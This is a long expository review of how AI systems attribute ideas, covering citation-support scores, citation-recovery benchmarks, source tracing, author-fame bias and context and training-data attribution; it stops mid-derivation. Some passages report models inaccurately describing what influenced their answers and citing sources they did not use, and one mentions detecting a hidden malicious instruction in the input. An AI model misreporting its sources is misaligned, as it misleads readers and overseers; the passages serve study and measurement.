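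Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On a larger set of 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.6 percent and precision from 87.6 to 91.0 percent. The standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger. Citations can also disappear after the first draft. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's deep-research agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations when it revised a report.

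In medicine, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50 and 90 percent of the answers. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported. The share is higher for answers than for statements because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. Software also did the checking in this study. In an earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88 percent of the time about whether a source was relevant.

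A related problem occurs in papers that AI agents write about their own experiments, where the source for a number is the agent's record of its results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 such papers against these records. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether the number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers. Similarly, a cited page can contain the same figure as a claim without supporting the claim.

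Human authors also cite works that do not support their claims. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies in which people checked statements in medical papers against the works they cited. About 25 percent of the citations had some error, and 12 percent had a major one, such as a source that did not support the statement or contradicted it. The 2025 update lowered the estimates to about 17 percent for all errors and 8 percent for major ones.

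These rates cover only statements that have a citation, so they should be compared with precision, not recall. AI-Q's precision of 88 percent implies an error rate of 12 percent, which is close to the human rate of major errors. Most of the models that Onweller and colleagues tested appear to do much worse. The comparison is rough because people judged the human citations while software judged the others, and because the human figures come only from medicine.

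### Correct citations and faithful ones

A system could have perfect precision and still have taken nothing from the sources it cites. If it answers from memory and then cites a document that agrees, as in the Berlin example, the citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added after the answer is written as unfaithful by design. Unfaithfulness doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to check a fact, but it does to one who wants to know where the answer came from.

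Wallat and colleagues tested whether a system that cites while writing does so faithfully. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the input should not change a faithful citation. Their test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first answered questions using Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it into a different passage and asked the question again.

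The phrase appeared again in 63 to 70 percent of the new answers. When it did, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time if the passage was random, 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent if the model had already cited it for something else.

The 57 percent probably overstates the problem, because a passage about penguins that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" could look like reasonable evidence, unlike a random passage with those words. The experiment is good evidence that matching words can attract a citation, but it shows less about where the answer came from, since the model may still have taken it from the original passage. Khan and Bhuyan found lower rates in a similar test on a smaller model, and neither experiment gives a rate for current commercial systems. A more direct test of the answer's source is to remove the cited document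 and see whether the model still gives the same answer.

### A supported claim that leaves out its originator

Suppose that Brown publishes a review article in 2020 that explains the argument of Smith's 1975 paper and cites the paper. When someone asks a research assistant program about the subject, it finds Brown's review, restates the argument in one sentence and cites the review. A reader who opens the review will agree that, according to Brown, the argument is as the program described it. The sentence is therefore fully supported, with citation recall and precision both at 100 percent. The citation may also be faithful, since the program may have got the argument from Brown, but the answer does not mention Smith.

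The scores would be the same if the program had cited Smith instead of Brown, or had cited both, as long as each work supports the sentence on its own. They can fall when the program gives proper credit. Suppose it cites both works, but the scoring software fails to recognize Smith's argument because she used older terminology. Brown's review supports the sentence on its own, so the software counts the citation to Smith as irrelevant, and precision drops to 50 percent. Likewise, a textbook would score better than Einstein's 1905 paper as a source for E = mc².

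Chatbots' choice of sources may also favor Brown. Amani and colleagues found that the pages chatbots cite tend to come from more popular websites than the search results as a whole, which probably favors widely read summaries over obscure originals.

Support scores measure whether a reader can check a claim against the source provided. Brown's review may well be the better source for that purpose, especially if it also covers García's objection and Müller's repair. But the scores do not measure whether the claim is true, whether the source influenced the answer, or who had the idea first. Training a system to raise these scores would not teach it to trace the idea past Brown's review to Smith.

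## Whether the credit goes to the right work

A model that credits Smith's argument to Brown's review can still get full marks on a test that checks only whether the cited source supports the claim. Citation recovery is a stricter test, in which researchers remove a citation from a passage in a published paper and ask a model to find the paper that the author cited.

One such passage says that simple changes to an image can defeat image-recognition software, and that one team broke Google's Cloud Vision API by adding noise. The answer is the paper "Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust to Noise", which models find easily because the passage contains most of the title. Another passage says that RCA lies between the statistical methods PCA and LDA in how it uses labeled data. The model has to identify RCA as relevant component analysis and then pick the right paper on it. In a 2025 test,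 none of five models did this.

### From CiteME to AttriCite

Most citations are unsuitable for such a test. In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) examined 200 passages from four older datasets and found that only 21 percent pointed to a single identifiable paper without naming it. Many of the others were too vague, or said only that the researchers had borrowed their settings from another paper. So four graduate students chose new passages by hand from machine-learning papers. The team then removed the 124 passages for which GPT-4o could name the cited paper from memory, which left 130.

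Twenty experts, with two minutes per passage, found 69.7 percent of the papers. Five more experts then tried passages that the first group had already done. For 93 percent of these passages, at least one of the two experts who tried it was right, so nearly all the passages seem solvable.

The team also built a program, CiteAgent, that lets a language model search Semantic Scholar (a large index of academic papers), read papers and select one. The search excludes the paper that the passage came from and anything published later. With GPT-4o, CiteAgent found 35.3 percent of the papers. With o1-preview, it found 61.3 percent, but o1-preview could name 38.7 percent without any tools, so much of its score probably came from memory.

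Press and colleagues looked at 50 of GPT-4o's failures. In half of them, the model had misread the passage, for example by searching for an author whose name belonged to the previous citation. In 32 percent, it chose a paper that matched only roughly. In the remaining 18 percent, it found a paper that discussed the right one and selected that paper instead. In one of these cases, GPT-4o wrote that the paper it had found was describing work by Hahn, but it chose that paper without looking for Hahn's.

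*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used the same 130 passages but also let models search the full text of papers, look for a phrase in one paper, and retrieve the sentences around the passage. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 45.1 percent. DeepSeek-R1 reached 68.1 percent, close to the 69.2 percent reported for people. The comparison somewhat favors the model, since the people had only two minutes and could not retrieve the surrounding text. On the 23 passages that every model had missed in an earlier run, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 15 percent and people 22 percent.

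DeepSeek-R1 may also have memorized some of the answers, because the 130 passages exclude only those whose answers GPT-4o had memorized. Choi and colleagues checked some short successful runs for signs of this and found that the models searched for terms from the passage rather than the answer's title.

*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, uses more recent passages and trains a small model for the task. The researchers automatically collected 7,607 passages from papers at five computer science conferences in 2024 and 2025, and tested models on 299 of the 2025 passages. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 350 passages from 2024. The model attempted each passage eight times, with up to five actions per attempt. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if the model selected the paper the author had cited and 0 otherwise, and training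 adjusted the parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely.

Training raised the model's accuracy from 49.4 to 59.8 percent. GPT-5.4-mini scored 63.7 percent, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 72.0 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 32.8 percent, but more than half of its runs ended in errors, so its score is a poor measure of how well it can identify sources. The researchers did not test people.

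| Study | Passages | Tools | Best model | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CiteME | 130, chosen by hand | Search titles and abstracts, read papers | 61.3% (o1-preview, partly from memory) | 69.7% |
| CiteGuard | The same 130 | Also search full texts, see nearby sentences | 68.1% (DeepSeek-R1) | 69.2% |
| AttriCite | 299, collected automatically | Search titles, abstracts and full texts; five actions | 72.0% (Gemma 4 31B) | Not tested |

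The AttriCite score is not directly comparable with the other two. To make sure each answer could be found, the researchers kept a passage only if a simple search using its words returned the cited paper among the first 20 results. This makes the test easier and excludes papers like Smith's that make the same point in different words. A program that searched for the first eight significant words of each passage and submitted the top result got 35.5 percent right.

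The AttriCite researchers also measured how often the cited paper appeared in the search results at all, and how often the model selected it when it did. Accuracy is the product of the two. For the trained model it was

0.6812 × 0.8773 ≈ 0.598.

In about four-fifths of its failures, the model never found the paper. Most of the improvement from training came from better searches. Given a passage about a "single direction" inside a model that controls whether it refuses a harmful request, the untrained model drifted into searching for cognitive psychology and neuroscience, while the trained one kept to the terms in the passage and found the paper at once.

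Recognizing the right paper can also be hard. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from CiteME paired with their correct sources and asked whether each source fitted. It accepted at most 17 percent of the pairs when given only the abstract, and at most 38 percent when given the full text. It rejected one paper because the passage used the phrase "Variational Information Maximization" and the title used "a variational approach to Information Maximization".

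### What a match measures

These tests score a model solely against what the original author chose to cite, which could be the origin of the idea, a later improvement, or whichever paper came to mind.

One CiteME passage mentions behavioral cloning, in which a program learns to imitate recorded actions. The passage's author cited a 1988 paper on ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle. CiteGuard suggested "A Framework for Behavioural Cloning", from 2001. Human reviewers considered both papers suitable, but only the cited paper counted as correct, and in this case it happened to be the earlier work.

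The opposite happened with an AttriCite passage that credits FlashAttention, a method for running language models, with using memory more efficiently, but cites the paper on the second version, FlashAttention-2. Qwen3-4B chose the original FlashAttention paper in every run, both before and after training, and was marked wrong each time. AttriCite calls this a genuine error because the passage cites a particular version. That is fair if the task is to identify the cited paper, but the original paper has a better claim to the idea.

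In a check of 100 AttriCite passages, reviewers found a plausible alternative source for 15. The cited paper directly supported the statement in 68 cases and only provided background in another 20. For CiteGuard, computer scientists judged whether the models' other suggestions were at least as good as the original citations. Counting the suggestions they approved raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 68.1 to 71.6 percent and GPT-4o's from 45.1 to 62.9 percent. This scoring is fairer to a model that finds a good source the author didn't use, but the reviewers judged how well each paper supported the claim, not whether the idea first appeared there.

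The choice of target matters even more when researchers train a model on it. If they reward the model for matching authors' citations, and authors in a field usually cite Brown for Smith's argument, the model will earn a reward for citing Brown but not for citing Smith. It would also earn a reward for citing Einstein's 1905 paper for E = mc², because authors cite that paper for the equation.

### Tracing what inspired a paper

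Another group of studies starts with a whole paper and looks for the earlier works that inspired it. For *PST-Bench* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), about 100 students, mostly from Chinese universities and research institutes, read 1,576 computer science papers and marked their sources. A reference counted as a source if it gave the paper its main idea or basic method, so that the paper could not have existed without it. One student marked each paper. Senior researchers then checked 100 papers and agreed with the marking in 94.

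The students were to mark only direct sources. If paper C builds on B, and B builds on A, then A is not a source of C, even if C cites A. Under this rule, if an essay takes Smith's argument from Brown's review, its source is Brown, not Smith. The rule is reasonable for a study of influence, but it means the data do not record who had an idea first.

Early models did badly at this task. Zhang and colleagues had each method rank a paper's references and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means every true source came above every other reference. GPT-4 scored 0.05. SciBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained on the students' answers, scored 0.32. The models saw only the text around each citation, which often doesn't reveal how important the work was. A competition on the same task followed in 2024. Chen, Wang and colleagues took third place by having existing language models reason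 about the paper's text, with no further training (*LLM-Powered Ensemble Learning for Paper Source Tracing*, 2024).

Later studies often use a language model to produce the answers. In *Sci-Reasoning*, Liu, Harmon and Zhang (2026) had GPT-5 read 3,819 prominent machine-learning papers and name the main predecessors of each. The team had a list of the correct predecessors for 77 papers, and GPT-5 found 89.7 percent of those predecessors. The team acknowledges that this method captures how researchers justify their work in print, which may differ from how they came up with it. A published paper can leave out failed experiments, lucky accidents and outside influences.

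For each of 207 recent computer science papers, *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had the lead author look through lists of earlier work and mark the papers that did help the project or could have. Some of the marked papers were new to the lead author, so not every one is a true source. But the finished papers cited more than 95 percent of the works marked for their project's central question. Given the finished papers with their bibliographies and asked to identify the inspirations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found an average of only 32.2 percent of the works marked for the central question, and in 28 percent of cases it missed all the most important ones.

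The gap between Gemini and GPT-5 probably arises because the two studies tested for different things, and because an author remembers much about a project that the published text leaves out. Gemini is unlikely to be that much worse at reading papers. An author's memory is also an imperfect standard. For one paper, Kim and colleagues compared the first author's choices with those of coauthors, who marked only 43 to 60 percent of the same works.

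It is also difficult to find these works from the research question alone, as someone starting the project would have to. The best search method placed 48 percent of the marked papers in its top 20 results. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51 percent with search tools, even though its training data may have included the finished papers. Similarity to the question did little to identify the marked papers, because the papers that authors rejected were at least as similar.

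Some recent projects deliberately look for the nearest source instead of the original one. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) asks a model whether the researchers would probably have had the same idea without a given paper, which tests for influence. But it tells the model to prefer recent predecessors to classic or foundational works. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) asks for papers mostly from about the previous three years. *LINEAGE* (2026) counts the earlier methods that a paper compared against in its experiments, but a paper can compare against a method that didn't inspire any of its ideas.

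One could try to reach the origin by repeating the step, from the essay to Brown and from Brown to Smith. *Ideas Have Genomes* (2026) contains 1,961 chains of this kind, each three to seven papers long, in ten fields. Experts began by nominating landmark and frontier papers, so the chains probably include few obscure ones. Models then extracted the ideas from the papers, and the experts checked the results. If a model traced a chain by itself, its errors would compound. A model that finds the right predecessor 90 percent of the time would trace three steps correctly 73 percent of the time, and one that finds it 32 percent of the time would do so only 3 percent of the time. The chain also breaks wherever someone failed to cite their source.

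### Famous authors and overlooked ones

Search tools give well-known papers an advantage in citation recovery. CiteAgent, CiteGuard and AttriCite all let the model sort results by number of citations. In AttriCite, this option takes the 100 most relevant papers and shows only the ten most cited, so a little-cited paper can drop out even if it was the best match. The model can also sort by relevance, and none of the three studies measured how often sorting by citations led it to the wrong paper.

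Citation counts are a poor guide to where an idea came from. In Zhang and colleagues' data, picking a paper's most-cited reference would identify its source less than 10 percent of the time. The most-cited references are often standard tools and datasets. By contrast, a 2006 paper on the TAGE branch predictor, which helps a processor guess what a program will do next, receives fewer than 20 citations a year, but most high-end ARM processors and AMD's Zen processors use designs that it inspired.

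The most direct evidence that fame affects attribution comes from quotations. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to attribute thousands of quotations. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame, measured by the number of Google results for the author's name. This is probably because famous authors appear more often in training text.

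The researchers matched authors from different groups who had similar numbers of Google results, to separate the effect of fame from the effects of race and gender. One of their two datasets has 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified only about a quarter of the authors overall, but their accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher for White men than for any other group. All 11 models were most accurate for White men. In the second dataset, which compares four racial groups, ten of the 11 were most accurate for White authors.

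Berman and colleagues also asked for a short summary of the context in which a quotation was written, without asking who wrote it. GPT-5.1 named no author for 47 percent of the quotations by White men, 60 percent of those by White women and Black men, and 64 percent of those by Black women. A summary doesn't have to name the author, so these omissions are not necessarily mistakes, but the difference between groups still affects whose work readers hear about.

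Including the author's name in the input removed most of the difference between groups for some models. GPT-5.1 then failed to name the right author for 3.6 to 4.6 percent of quotations across the four groups. Llama 4 Maverick still failed for 15 percent of quotations from White men and 26 percent from Black women. Looking sources up therefore seems to reduce this bias, at least in the better models, but doesn't always eliminate it.

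These results may not carry over to academic ideas, because recognizing a quotation depends on remembering its wording, and two equally famous people can differ in how often others quote them. A 2025 experiment by Jiangen He, which Berman and colleagues describe, is closer to academic citation. He gave models lists of references, changed the authors' names to clearly male or female ones, and asked the models to choose the relevant works. The models tended to prefer works with male authors' names.

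### Whether credit can be left to models

Radu and Rocher argue that researchers should not rely on language models to assign credit. A model is not an author and cannot be held responsible for its mistakes, so whoever uses its text must take responsibility for every claim and credit each idea to its original author. They worry that models will further reduce the credit given to people who already get too little. They write that research led by women tends to receive fewer citations than comparable research led by men, and that work by beginners, amateurs and underrepresented groups tends to receive fewer than follow-up work by established researchers.

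The recovery results partly support their caution. At the best accuracy so far, 72 percent, a model filling in 40 missing citations would choose a different paper from the author's about 11 times. Some of its choices would be just as good, but even if every passage with a plausible alternative were among those 11, about five choices would still be wrong. People given two minutes per passage do no better, but someone writing a paper has more time and usually knows the literature. Nobody seems to have compared models with authors working under those conditions.

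It is less clear that models are more biased than people. Berman and colleagues did not test any humans, and the unfair patterns that Radu and Rocher describe come from human citations. A model that perfectly matched authors' citations would reproduce those patterns. So neither better recovery scores nor going back to citing without models would address Radu and Rocher's worry about overlooked researchers.

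Their point about responsibility does not depend on how accurate models are, and it still allows authors to use models to suggest sources. DeepSeek-R1 found the cited paper in at least one of ten attempts for 84.6 percent of the CiteME passages, and an author could read the suggestions and decide which deserves the credit. But this helps only an author who knows that a citation is missing. In a recovery test, a marker in the passage shows where the citation belongs. The scholar whose essay repeats Smith's argument has no such marker and thinks the argument is their own, so they have no reason to search for a source.

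## Which of the supplied papers shaped an idea

Suppose the scholar gives the model eight papers and asks for a research idea. The transcript shows which papers the model received, so there are only eight candidates to test. Context attribution measures how much each document in the input affected the output. The basic test applies the definition of influence directly by removing one document, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much the model's probabilities for the same output change.

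### Removing documents from the input

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced this problem under the name "context attribution". The method aims to find the supplied text that influenced a model's output, whether or not that text supports it. If a model misreads a sentence in a news article and writes something false, a check for support finds nothing, but context attribution should identify the misread sentence.

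The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes each source in turn and needs one run of the model per source, which takes a lot of compute when the sources are the sentences of a long document. ContextCite removes a random half or so of the sentences at once, records how probable the original response still is, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits an equation in which each sentence raises or lowers the (rescaled) probability by a fixed amount, and uses those amounts as the scores. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few of them. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the input, it got the highest score more than 95 percent of the time. This is an easy case because the instruction was meant to take over the whole response.

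Later work has reduced the computation further. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under a stability assumption, the number of runs needed to estimate all the leave-one-out scores depends on the required accuracy, not the length of the prompt. With only eight papers, though, leave-one-out takes nine runs, so no shortcut is needed.

### Scoring each part of an idea

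*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies leave-one-out to research ideas. Ten models wrote 45,000 ideas on 15 topics in machine learning. For 37,500 of these, the model received the titles and abstracts of eight recent papers that the researchers selected in one of five ways. For the other 7,500, it received only the topic. Each idea has a title, a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a validation plan. The main attribution analysis covers five of the topics, with 20 ideas from each combination of model and paper set.

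To score a paper, the researchers keep the finished idea exactly as it is and go through it token by token. At each position the model gives its probabilities for the next token twice, once with all eight papers in the input and once with that paper missing. The preceding words of the idea are the same both times. Call the two sets of probabilities P and Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are by comparing each with their average, M:

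M = ½(P + Q)

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(t) ln[P(t)/M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) ln[Q(t)/M(t)],

where the sums run over every token t that could come next. The paper's score for a part of the idea is the average over the n tokens in that part:

score = (1/n) × [JS(P₁, Q₁) + JS(P₂, Q₂) + … + JS(Pₙ, Qₙ)].

For example, suppose that only two tokens are possible at some position. With the paper, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and without it they are 0.5 and 0.5. The average is (0.65, 0.35), so

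½[0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35)] ≈ 0.027

½[0.5 ln(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.35)] ≈ 0.024

and the divergence is about 0.051 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The minimum is 0, when the paper makes no difference, and the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693. If this part of the idea had just one more token, and the paper made no difference to it, the paper's score would be about 0.025.

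Finally, the researchers divide each score by the total for all eight papers. If the eight scores for this part added up to 0.1, the paper's share would be about 25 percent. They call the paper with the largest share the leading paper for that part.

The method adapts one that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used in *Attributing Response to Context*. They removed single sentences and added up the divergences instead of averaging them. They chose this divergence partly because it is always finite and is symmetric, so swapping P and Q doesn't change the result. Because of this symmetry, a paper that made the idea less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. For example, if the probabilities had been (0.5, 0.5) with the paper and (0.8, 0.2) without it, the score would still be 0.051, even if the model wrote the first token, which the paper made less likely.

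Converting the scores to shares also hides how large they were. Scores of 0.2 for one paper and 0.1 for each of the other seven give the same shares as scores of 0.002 and 0.001. So an idea that came almost entirely from the model's training would still have a paper with the largest share.

### A few papers lead most ideas

In 79.3 percent of ideas, only one or two papers between them led all four parts, and in 39.5 percent a single paper led all four. If each part's leading paper were picked independently at random from the eight, one or two papers would cover all four parts only about 10 percent of the time. Some concentration is expected because the parts of an idea are about the same thing.

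One idea from Gemma 4 proposes a way to keep continuous diffusion language models from generating harmful content. The supplied papers included LangFlow, which presents such a model, and TraceRouter, which makes models safer by blocking the internal pathways that carry harmful content. TraceRouter had 67.6 percent of the attribution for the core idea and 60.1 percent for the approach, while LangFlow had the largest share for the motivation and the validation plan. These scores fit the text, which proposes applying techniques "similar to TraceRouter" to diffusion models. But the name itself probably raised TraceRouter's score, because a model that hadn't been given the paper would be unlikely to write that name.

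The score also depends on wording more generally. Without a certain paper, the model might have proposed the same idea in different words. Removing that paper would then make the original words less probable, so the paper would get a high score even though the idea did not depend on it.

Keeping the earlier text fixed can cause the opposite error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the source for the birth year has little effect on the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. Similarly, if an idea's title or motivation names a method, the model may be able to predict much of the approach without the paper the method came from.

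The order of the papers strongly affects how much attribution each one receives. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the same eight papers, whichever came first received 21.7 to 34.5 percent of the attribution, depending on the model. An equal share would be 12.5 percent, and no other position got more than 16.4 percent. Models may rely more on what comes first, or deleting the first paper may disturb the rest of the input more. Either way, moving Smith's paper to the top of the list would probably raise its share. Doubling the length of a paper's title and abstract was also associated with an extra 4.62 percentage points, whereas relevance to the topic had no clear effect of its own.

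Two ideas generated from the same eight papers had the same leading paper for a given part 38.7 to 43.2 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random picks. The order of the papers may also explain part of this result, because if the first paper tends to lead, ideas generated from the same list will tend to have the same leading paper.

There is better evidence that the papers matter as a set, because it comes from models writing new ideas instead of rescoring old ones. Ideas from a single set of papers were 5.6 to 17.9 percent less diverse than ideas written without papers. When the researchers pooled ideas from different sets, diversity was 10.2 to 18.1 percent higher than without papers for four of the five selection methods. Changing the papers therefore changes what the models propose, but this doesn't identify which of the eight papers was responsible.

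Wang and colleagues also had people rank the papers by their connection to each part of an idea. The correlation between the attribution scores and the human ratings was 0.454, compared with only 0.360 between human raters. The scores agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but neither agreement is strong. The raters could see only which papers resembled the idea, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the scores measure influence. Wang and colleagues suggest rating different kinds of contribution separately, since one paper may supply the problem and another the method.

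### Asking the model which papers it used

Asking the model which papers shaped an idea would be much simpler. Wang and colleagues did so after each idea was finished, and for 77.58 percent of idea parts the model's list included the highest-scoring paper. That number is hard to interpret by itself, because a model could often match by giving much the same list whatever the idea, if the list contained the papers that usually score highest.

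To test for this, the researchers replaced each list with the one the model had given for another idea from the same eight papers, comparing core idea with core idea and so on. The match fell to 52.97 percent. A general habit of naming certain papers can account for a match of about 53 percent, and the other 24.61 points depend on the specific idea. The result was similar when the model had to name its sources while writing. The match was 71.89 percent with the idea's own list and 48.36 percent with another idea's list.

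The control rules out a fixed list, but it does not show that the model knows what influenced it. A model that reread its finished idea and listed the most similar papers would also pass, because those papers differ from idea to idea. The attribution scores cannot settle the question because they depend on wording and order. The scores and the model's reports can agree because both respond to the same thing, such as a distinctive term shared by the idea and an abstract. Wang and colleagues therefore don't treat the models' reports as ground truth.

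In one disagreement between the attribution score and the model's report, GLM-4 had written an idea called "Indra Representation Hypothesis for Generative Model Alignment Across Modalities". One of its eight papers, "The Indra Representation Hypothesis for Multimodal Alignment", had 82.73 percent of the attribution for the approach. GLM-4 left this paper out and listed three on image generation and visual reasoning, which together had 10.25 percent, so the score is plainly right here. In another case the top two papers had 36.73 and 36.63 percent, and the model named only the second. This counted as a disagreement, although the difference is negligible.

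*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report what influenced their answers on a simpler task, where influence is easier to establish. The researchers asked factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the model to say what its answer relied on. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present, but at most once in four attempts without it. Nine of the eleven frontier models acknowledged influential suggestions only 1 to 31 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 percent of them, but it also said it had relied on 65 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

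Training can improve how accurately models report what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues took models' own answers, corrected only the final statement of what the answer relied on, and trained four open models on the result. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Guessing scores 0.50, and the best frontier model scored 0.66 on a larger set of questions. The improvement carried over only partly to kinds of information the models had not trained on. The method also requires answers that clearly either match a suggestion or don't, which is seldom possible with research ideas.

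Citations that a model adds to its own text have similar problems. *OmniTrace* (2026) studied models that handle documents, audio and video. Hiding the parts of a document that an attribution method picked out had 1.7 times the effect of hiding the same number of parts that the model cited. For video, the two effects were about equal.

### Papers that overlap or combine

Leave-one-out can underestimate a paper's influence when other papers contain the same idea. Suppose the eight papers include Smith's article and Brown's review, which explains Smith's argument. If the model can get the argument from either one, removing only one changes little. Both get scores near zero, although removing both would make the argument disappear.

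The opposite can happen when an idea needs two papers. Suppose the idea is to fix the error that García found in Smith's argument, and the model would hardly ever think of it without both papers. Removing either one then accounts for the whole effect, so adding the two results counts that effect twice.

The Shapley value, from game theory, handles both cases by averaging a paper's effect over every order in which the papers could be added to the input. In the table, a paper's effect is the change in the probability that the model produces the idea. These probabilities are invented.

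| Papers | Both present | Only one present | Neither present | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith and Brown (overlap) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Smith and García (combine) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values add up to the total effect of 0.8 in both rows, but they don't distinguish the two situations. They also give Brown as much credit as Smith, because the calculation ignores who had the idea first. For eight papers, an exact calculation needs up to 256 runs instead of nine. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by having a language model rate how well each source supports each key point of an answer, then calculating Shapley values from those ratings. This divides credit for supporting the answer, which may differ from influencing it.

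In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of duplicates in long documents, where a figure in a chart often appears again in the text. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and hid the passage that was supposed to contain the answer. When the fact also appeared elsewhere in the input, 76 to 94 percent of the answers were still correct. When they hid every copy they had identified, this fell to 20 to 53 percent. The numbers are approximate because each model had only 25 to 32 questions, but the drop was large for all four. ContextCite divided the credit among the copies, so the original passage scored about a third as high as a passage with no duplicate.

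Hiding all copies of a fact shows whether the answer depended on that fact but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, not which copy the model used. Similarly, removing both Smith's article and Brown's review could show that the idea depended on Smith's argument, but not which of the two the model took it from.

### Ideas the model already knew

A model may also have learned a paper's ideas in training, and editing the input can't remove them. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by using papers from 2026 and, for their main comparison of ways to select papers, models from 2025. Those models could not have trained on the papers, but they might have learned the same concepts from earlier work.

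In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether leave-one-out can detect when a model draws on its memory. They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the changed fact, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had used its memory. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the claims tested came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of these, about the same rate as for claims from the passages.

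Leave-one-out did little to identify the claims that came from memory. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, it would rank the two correctly only 54 to 67 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A method that compared the model's probabilities for the date itself, with and without all the passages, averaged 79 percent, but it mostly detected whether the model could already supply the fact, not whether its answer came from memory. One model could supply the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but in 191 of those cases its answer still matched the altered passages.

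In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on one set of cybersecurity documents and withheld another. They supplied passages based on both sets and tried to use the scores from four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to tell which passages the model had already learned. The best result was 52 percent correct, with 50 percent expected by chance. The training also changed which passages scored highest, even with the same questions and passages.

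Trinh and colleagues count it as a failure when a relevant passage gets a low score because the model had already learned its content. As a measure of influence, though, a low score can be correct, since the model might have written the same thing without the passage. A low score doesn't mean that the passage's author deserves no credit.

Suppose Smith's article is both among the eight papers and in the model's training data. Removing it from the input might barely change the model's predictions, and a recent paper that happened to be first in the list could receive the largest share of the attribution. The argument would still be Smith's, and her article might have influenced the output through training. Wang and colleagues state that their scores reflect changes in the model's predictions and do not establish the scientific origins of ideas. The test also cannot score a paper that was never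 in the input, such as Smith's in the original ChatGPT case.

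## Which training documents shaped an output

If Smith's article affected the scholar's essay, it probably did so through the model's training. Training-data attribution means estimating which training documents affected an output. This is much harder than testing eight papers in a prompt, because there are billions of candidates and nobody can simply delete one from a finished model.

### Retraining without a document

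The ideal test is to train the model again on everything except Smith's article and see whether the scholar's paragraph becomes less probable. Researchers usually express this as a change in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, so a less probable paragraph has a higher loss.

Each such test requires a full training run. Someone who already suspected Smith's article might be able to run one on a small model, but someone with no particular document in mind would have to leave out every document in turn. The training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contain 3.2 billion documents, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues report in *OLMoTrace* (2025), so testing them all would take 3.2 billion training runs.

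Retraining a model once without a document could give a misleading measure of that document's influence. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Removing one article out of billions may well change the model less than these random choices do. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the measured effect of leaving out one document is highly sensitive to this randomness.

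### Estimating the effect from the finished model

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if a document were removed from its training data. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation below follows Sindlinger and colleagues.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over n documents. Now give one document, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

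average loss over all n documents + ε × loss on z.

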